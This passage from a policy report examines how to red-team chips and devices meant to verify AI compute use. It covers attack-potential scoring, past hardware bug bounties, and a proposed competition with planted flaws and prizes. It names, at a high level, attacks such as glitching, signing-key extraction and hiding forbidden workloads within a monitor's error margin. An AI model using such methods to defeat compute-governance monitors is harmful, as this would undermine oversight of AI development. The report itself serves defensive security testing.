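- 14–19: Moderate
- 20–24: High
- 25 or more: Beyond High

A product is only as strong as the easiest attack that succeeds against it. It passes at the highest level only if no successful attack scores below 25. Common Criteria describes the values used for scoring as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them.

The table scores two kinds of remote FETT participant and a laboratory that owns many samples. All three columns assume that the attack succeeds.

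| Factor (possible points) | Average FETT participant | FETT participant who works for three months | Laboratory with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (0–19) | 1 (22 hours within a week) | 10 | 13 (four months) |
| Expertise (0–8) | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge (0–11) | 0 (public design) | 0 (public design) | 3 (documents under a confidentiality agreement) |
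| Window of opportunity (0–10) | 0 (private copy in the cloud) | 0 (private copy in the cloud) | 0 (owns the chips) |
| Equipment (0–9) | 0 (ordinary computer) | 0 (ordinary computer) | 7 (ion beam) |
| Total | 7 | 16 | 31 |
| Rating | Basic | Moderate | Beyond High |

The average participant's time comes from DARPA's totals, and the other values are assumptions. Many participants were probably proficient rather than expert, which would lower their score by three. The leading researcher took no more than about three months to find the flaws in Sanctum and CHERI, so on these assumptions neither design would pass at the two highest levels.

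A product can pass at the highest level even if an attacker with a modest budget could break it. An attack that takes one expert seven months, with public documents, an ordinary computer and unlimited access, scores 19 + 6 = 25, which is Beyond High. The expert's salary might be $150,000. The scale also gives the same score for time to any attack longer than six months, whether it takes seven months or the several years that a chip's owner might have.

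The same attack scores lower when the attacker owns the hardware. An attack that needs at least a hundred samples normally gets ten points for the window of opportunity, because an outsider would struggle to obtain them. It gets zero if the attacker owns a data centre and already has them. A rating calculated for outsiders therefore has to be recalculated if the owner is the suspect.

### The version for smartcards

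European evaluators use a different version of the scale for smartcards and similar chips. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, evaluators give each attack two scores and add them. The identification score covers finding the attack and showing that it succeeds, and the exploitation score covers repeating it on another chip with written instructions. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, gives the thresholds as 16 for Basic, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High. In this version the label describes the attackers that the product can resist, so the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable.

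GlobalPlatform (2025) shows the calculation for a voltage glitch that makes a device accept forged firmware. This version of the calculation is for larger security devices, but it also scores identification and exploitation separately. Each phase gets 14 points, and the total of 28 counts as moderate resistance.

The laboratory from the table would score as follows on the smartcard version, if it takes several days to repeat the attack on each chip:

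| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 3 | 0 |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 14 |

The sum is 36, so a chip whose easiest successful attack looked like this would count as resistant to attackers with high potential. If every chip contained the same master key, the score would fall to 22, though a separate rule about bespoke equipment would probably lift the rating to Moderate. The score falls because ENISA gives no points for exploitation once an attacker has extracted a shared key, since anyone can then use it. A chip maker can avoid losing these points by giving each chip its own key, which raises the rating here more than making the first break considerably harder would.

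The smartcard version also limits which attacks count as practical. If a maker builds 20,000 chips, an attack that uses up 1,025 of them during identification counts as impractical. That limit is reasonable for a thief who has to collect bank cards, but the owner of a large cluster might have several times that many chips in one building.

Equipment ratings depend mainly on price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, anything between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialised, and more expensive equipment is bespoke. ENISA lists a high-end laser workstation as specialised. A home-built laser for under €1,000, such as the one used against the RP2350, would be standard by price, and that rating lowers the score by two points in each phase. The interposers used to steal attestation keys from servers would be standard too. ENISA expects to revise its tables as tools get cheaper, so an old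 certificate may overstate how well a chip resists attack today.

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing, after the initial analysis, to certify a new chip at the highest level. FETT's processors each received nearly four times as much labour on average. But certification evaluators have laboratory equipment and the maker's documents, and can ask for special samples with some protections switched off. They also have a list of known attacks to try, while bounty hunters can skip any that look tedious.

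Even a thorough evaluation doesn't produce an estimate of how many flaws remain. Sundell, Torkar and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical software can follow every step of the relevant standard and still have no estimate of the faults left. They propose estimating the number statistically from test results. Evaluators of security chips could do something similar by planting a few flaws in the samples they send to a laboratory and recording how many it finds.

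## How far the exercises match the needs of AI verification

Several groups that propose chip-based AI verification also want people to attack the hardware before anyone relies on it, and funders have offered some money for this. But a limited search in October 2026 found no public bounty, prize or hacking competition on hardware built for AI verification, so exercises on other hardware are still the closest evidence available.

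### What the proposals ask for

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the most direct call for a bounty. It argues that AI chips should have features that report on their use and can enforce export licences. It recommends that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, start bug bounties and red-teaming programmes, in which hired experts attack a system as a real opponent would. It suggests starting with a public prize for flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale.

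CNAS also proposes that the US Commerce Department license exports to riskier destinations as a chip's security features improve, while the red teams look for remaining flaws. This would give chip makers a commercial reason to accept testing, but also a reason to prefer an easy test, so somebody else should choose the testers.

Baker and colleagues want development and pilot programmes to come first, then "world-class red teaming", then manufacture. For the red teaming, they suggest an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, or attacks by intelligence agencies. They chose this order because the organisations needed for the later steps have little time to spare.

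Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million programme to develop flexHEG, their small monitoring processor in a protective enclosure. They want red teams to attack the enclosure, the processor, the software that checks workloads and finally the complete system, but they qualify the first two requests with "ideally" and "if possible". They estimate that adapting the enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years and designing the processor 10 to 40, but they give no separate estimate for attacking either.

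The report by O'Gara and colleagues came out of a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It describes possible attacks on each mechanism it covers, and treats protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* goes into the most detail about how to organise the attacks. Longview, which advises donors, expected to award $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for all its work on such mechanisms, including testing. It was open to three formats:

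- dedicated teams paid to break a mechanism;
- closed competitions for vetted teams, with plenty of time and resources;
- open competitions that anyone could enter.

Longview Philanthropy wanted tests of features that AI chips such as the H100 already have, especially secure boot, and was most interested in flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture. It also proposed contests in which some participants build bandwidth limiters and others try to break them. These limiters restrict how fast data can leave a server so that thieves can't copy an AI model's weights. Longview hoped that testing would either find flaws or credibly demonstrate their absence, even to people without technical training. Demonstrating their absence is much harder, because a test that finds no flaws is only weak evidence that there are none.

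### What funders and governments have run

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants totaling $4.1 million. The largest, $1.2 million, went to the engineering company Amodo Design, and another $461,000 went to TamperSec. The fund describes every grant as general support and mentions no attack exercises, though recipients may have spent some of the money on testing.

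Longview's call closed in June 2025. The search found no list of the resulting grants, so it's unclear whether Longview paid for any attacks. The search also found no sign of the CISA prize or the NIST competition. Intelligence agencies may have run their own tests but would be unlikely to announce them.

The government contest closest to the needs of AI verification is part of *Scaling Trust*, a programme run by ARIA, the British public research funder that also commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report. ARIA is putting nearly £50 million into ways for AI agents to work together securely. The programme's Arena will be a physical site where agents trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will run businesses there, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The strongest teams will share a prize pool of several million pounds.

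The Arena will test how the agents deal with each other, not whether a chip can prove what it computed. But the two fields overlap. Amodo Design is one of the companies building the Arena with ARIA, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* confirms that the programme's research grants can cover tamper-resistant hardware. A government could reuse much of this format to test a verification device.

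### How the exercises compare with the requirement

The last column of the table is a judgement about what a verifier would need if the chip's owner, possibly a state, were suspected of cheating.

| | FETT | Hack@DAC | RP2350 challenge (2024) | Intel, AMD and NVIDIA bounties | AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design access | Full source for at least two designs | Full RTL | Public documentation | Product only | Complete design, firmware and layout |
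| Physical access | None | None | Full | Attacks that open the case excluded | Full |
| Samples | Emulated copies | None | Unlimited, at $1.10 each | Researchers supply their own | Enough to destroy dozens |
| Duration | 3 months | 2 months, then an 8-hour final (2018) | 145 days | Open-ended | A year or more |
| Prize | Up to at least $50,000 | No sum found | $20,000 to each of four winners | Up to $100,000 at Intel; none for hardware at NVIDIA | Enough to pay for months of expert work |
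| Planted flaws | Only in demonstration software | Yes, 21 in 2018 | None | None | Yes, at several levels of difficulty |
| Whole system or part | Processor and its software | Chip design | One chip | Each vendor's own products | Device, enclosure, connection and server |
| Retest after repair | Three or four of ten flaws | None found | No new prize for the same attacks | Possible, since the offer stays open | After every fix |

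None of these exercises gave attackers both the complete design and the finished chip. FETT's attackers had source code but no chip to glitch, and the RP2350's attackers had the chip but not its full design. Someone with both can look up which instruction to glitch, which removes much of the trial and error from a physical attack. A device that survived both exercises could still fail against such an attacker.

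The exercises also tested parts of a system more than the whole. Hasan and colleagues could not say whether the missing check they found in one module of NVIDIA's open accelerator made a complete chip vulnerable. A separate verification device also depends on the rest of the system. Petrie and Aarne consider a device that plugs into a PCIe slot, the standard socket for add-on cards, and reads the accelerator's memory. They warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings, because the data passes through several other components before reaching the device. The device would then sign a false record even if nobody had broken into it.

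Retesting matters because a repair can introduce new flaws. Raspberry Pi fixed four of the five published weaknesses in the RP2350, but its second prize was for a different kind of attack. Owners of the revised chip therefore have less evidence about the new boot code than the publicity around the first contest might suggest.

### Can testing make on-chip features good enough?

CNAS is fairly optimistic about putting verification on the AI chip itself. It says AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sell chips with many of the necessary features, and thinks the leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years. It accepts that the current features would not stop a well-funded attacker with physical access, and proposes hardening them in stages, using red teams and bounties to find remaining flaws.

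Baker and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They write that most high-performance chips lack a region used only for security, and that NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a processor that also has other jobs. Because chip makers also put performance first, Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have flaws that nobody can repair, unless there is a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. They therefore see advantages in separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone.

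Like CNAS, Baker and colleagues want red-teaming, and they allow that existing on-chip features might turn out to be secure enough. They disagree with CNAS mainly about what happens after a test finds a flaw. CNAS expects the maker to patch it or harden the next generation of chips, while Baker and colleagues worry about the expensive chips already in data centres.

Some evidence supports CNAS's view. Baker and colleagues themselves cite the iPhone, whose secure boot people often defeated in the early to mid-2010s. More recently, publicly known methods have worked only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for several years. Years of public attacks probably contributed to this improvement, although private attacks may still work. Raspberry Pi also improved the RP2350 quickly, putting the repaired chip on sale a little over six months after announcing the results.

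But the RP2350 also shows the problem with finding flaws late, since owners of the original chip had no defence against two of the attacks. A $1.10 chip is fairly easy to replace, but if the same kind of flaw were found in a $30,000 AI chip, a verifier would have to choose between paying an enormous amount for replacements and relying on a record it can't trust.

The case for open designs is stronger, whether the hardware is on the chip or beside it. Because anyone can read OpenTitan's source code, an automated scan that cost $146 was able to find five unknown flaws in it. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues described a hardware security laboratory that does "90%" of its red-teaming on open-source hardware. Such hardware is easier to study, and its developers are more willing to change it. AI chip makers are unlikely to publish a whole accelerator, but they could publish the block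 that does the verification.

The exercises give less support to the idea that small, dedicated devices are hard to break. Outsiders have broken both the small RP2350 and Google's Titan M, a chip that does little except security. The expert who described the laboratory also told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every hardware security module it had got hold of. (These are components used only for security.)

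Some separate devices may be hard to break. Petrie and Aarne list four devices from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and report that nobody had publicly broken any of them by April 2025. Attackers did break an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the newer devices resist tampering, so these may remain unbroken partly because few people have tried. Separate devices are clearly cheaper for an owner or verifier to replace, but it is much less certain that they are harder to break.

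*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each AI chip, each checking separately that the chip has permission to run. An attacker with a laser could then no longer defeat the protection by disturbing one signature check, as happened with the RP2350. But if all the blocks share a design, a mistake in that design would appear in every block. A competition to find flaws in one block's source code would be cheap and very valuable, because the whole scheme depends on that code.

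Separate devices also have a weakness that ordinary hacking contests don't test. The devices infer what a chip is doing from its network traffic or power use, so their measurements have a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think such devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. An owner could hide a forbidden workload within the margin of error without breaking any security protections, and an exercise should offer a prize for doing so.

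### An exercise for a small verification device

Suppose a developer has built a device like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, a simple processor in a tamper-evident enclosure that connects to an AI accelerator and signs records of the accelerator's work. The following exercise would test it more thoroughly than any of the four in the table. The sums and team numbers are illustrative assumptions.

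In a competition designed for AI verification, the organisers would publish the processor's source code, firmware and layout, along with drawings of the enclosure. In FETT, the leading researcher found the flaws in MIT's Sanctum after reading its published code. The developer would lose any protection from secrecy, but a state would probably obtain the files anyway, and neither side in an agreement is likely to trust a device it can't inspect.

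**Planted flaws.** The organisers would plant 60 flaws at three levels of difficulty. To set the levels, they could first run a current AI model on the design and then give a paid team a month with it:

| Level | Found by the AI model? | Found by the paid team? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | – |
| Medium | No | Yes |
| Hard | No | No |

The 2018 Hack@DAC result shows why flaws need to be planted at separate levels of difficulty. Competitors found 48% of the planted flaws, but many of those were easy, so nobody knows how they would have done on harder ones. With 20 flaws at each level, the organisers could measure a separate rate for each. These rates would still be rough, since finding all 20 hard flaws would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was above about 86%.

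Competitors must not be able to find the planted flaws by comparing two versions of the code, as language models did with Hack@DAC designs. The organisers should therefore release the flawed version first and the real one three months later. If the device reuses parts of OpenTitan, which Petrie and Aarne suggest as a possible foundation, they would also have to rewrite those parts so that a comparison with OpenTitan's public code reveals less. This order delays outside review of the real design by three months. It also requires a batch of deliberately weak chips, which need a permanent mark so that nobody can install them in a real data centre.

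Twenty vetted teams would receive 50 devices each, and anyone else could buy them. The RP2350 attacks all needed physical access, and IOActive's took several days per chip on an expensive machine. The organisers should pay for time on such machines, because otherwise only teams that own one could attempt these attacks. They should also provide complete AI servers, since stolen processor keys have already made unprotected workloads on NVIDIA chips look protected. Servers are too expensive to give every team one, so teams would have to share them and sometimes wait.

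Each team would also be paid for 1,000 hours of work, for a total of 20,000 hours on one device, compared with FETT's 13,000 hours across about seven processors. Paying for time would cost much more than offering only a prize, but if nobody succeeded, the organisers would at least know that capable people had tried.

**Staged prizes.** The organisers would pay more as an attack came closer to useful cheating:

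| Achievement | Prize |
|---|---|
| Learn part of a secret, or get past one protection | $10,000 |
| Read the signing key from one device | $50,000 |
| Get a test verifier to accept a false record, or hide a forbidden workload | $250,000 |
| Repeat this on ten new devices without an inspector noticing | $1 million |

Raspberry Pi's second challenge also invites partial results, which show designers where protections are weakening. The top prize reflects the European rules for smartcards, which score the first successful attack separately from repeating it. An owner who wants to misuse thousands of chips has to repeat the attack many times, unless the first attack yields something that works on all the chips.

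The teams should not know any of the secrets beforehand, so that reading one correctly proves the attack worked. Every team that independently finds a flaw should receive some money, because duplicate reports help to estimate how many flaws remain. The organisers would need a large reserve for these payments, much of which they might never spend. The top prize might also tempt an engineer on the project to sell what they know, so the developer's staff and contractors should be ineligible.

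The exercise would stay open for a year, because successful attacks can take time. FETT apparently had no successes in its first half, and nobody claimed the RP2350 prize in the first month. A year of testing would delay deployment by a year, unless the developer accepts the risk of manufacturing the hardware before testing ends.

**A rerun after each fix.** Every revised device would go back to the teams for three months, with the same prizes. DARPA confirmed repairs for fewer than half of FETT's flaws before the bounty ended. If each revision takes six months, as the RP2350's did, two rounds of repairs add a year and a half:

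12 + 2 × (6 + 3) = 30 months

An exercise that began in January 2027 would end in mid-2029. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, so testing this thorough doesn't fit their original schedule. A verifier that needed the device sooner could install the first version after a year and replace it later, which is another reason to keep the device cheap and separate from the accelerator.

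The whole exercise might cost about $8 million, before the manufacture of the flawed and revised chips:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for the teams' time | 20 teams × 1,000 hours × $100 | $2 million |
| Devices | 20 teams × 50 × $500 | $0.5 million |
| Ion beam time | 5 teams × 100 hours × $500 | $0.25 million |
| Two AI servers | 16 GPUs × $30,000 | $0.48 million |
| Organisers, judges and planting flaws | 10 person-years × $200,000 | $2 million |
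| Prize reserve | – | $3 million |
| Total | | $8.2 million |

This is twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for all flexHEG research in 2024, and most of the maximum that Longview expected to award. A government could afford it. It would also fit within a budget in the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range, but it would take up most of a budget at the lower end.

Raspberry Pi excluded residents of several countries from its competition, but an exercise meant to support an agreement between the United States and China would need strong teams from both, because each government would probably trust its own experts' failure to break the device more than the other side's. Export controls and worries about espionage would make joint participation hard to arrange, especially if the shared servers contained the latest AI chips.

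### What such an exercise still could not show

A state that found a serious flaw could keep it secret. It could also enter a team, collect prizes for minor flaws and save the most serious one for later. A million dollars is very little compared with the value of secretly evading an agreement on AI. Duplicate reports wouldn't reveal this, because somebody who never reports doesn't appear in the figures.

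Attacks by intelligence agencies, which Baker and colleagues suggest, would help only partly. These agencies probably have the best attackers, but each would have a reason not to tell the other side about the flaws it finds. A verifier could learn which flaws its own agency had found without learning what the owner's agency had found. Repeated public exercises make keeping a flaw secret less attractive, because another team may find the same flaw and get it fixed.

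The devices in data centres may also differ from the ones the teams attacked. A factory could alter some of them, or the owner could swap them after delivery. Verifiers could take a random sample of installed devices apart and compare them with the published design. If a fraction *f* of the devices has been altered and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

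If 1% of the devices were altered, 300 inspections would catch at least one about 95% of the time, assuming that inspectors always recognise an altered device. But if the owner needs to alter only ten devices out of 100,000, 300 inspections would catch one about 3% of the time. Rules that an owner can evade with a few altered devices, such as a limit on the size of a training cluster, would need far more inspections or some other check.

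Software updates can make the deployed device differ from the tested one even if nobody cheats. Petrie and Aarne want authorised parties to be able to change a device's rules and the code that checks them, and any change could introduce a flaw that the teams never had a chance to find. A verifier can require each device to attest to its software version, and can refuse versions that haven't been through the exercise. But when someone discovers a new flaw, the verifier would have to choose between leaving it open for another three months of testing and installing a repair that no outsider has attacked.
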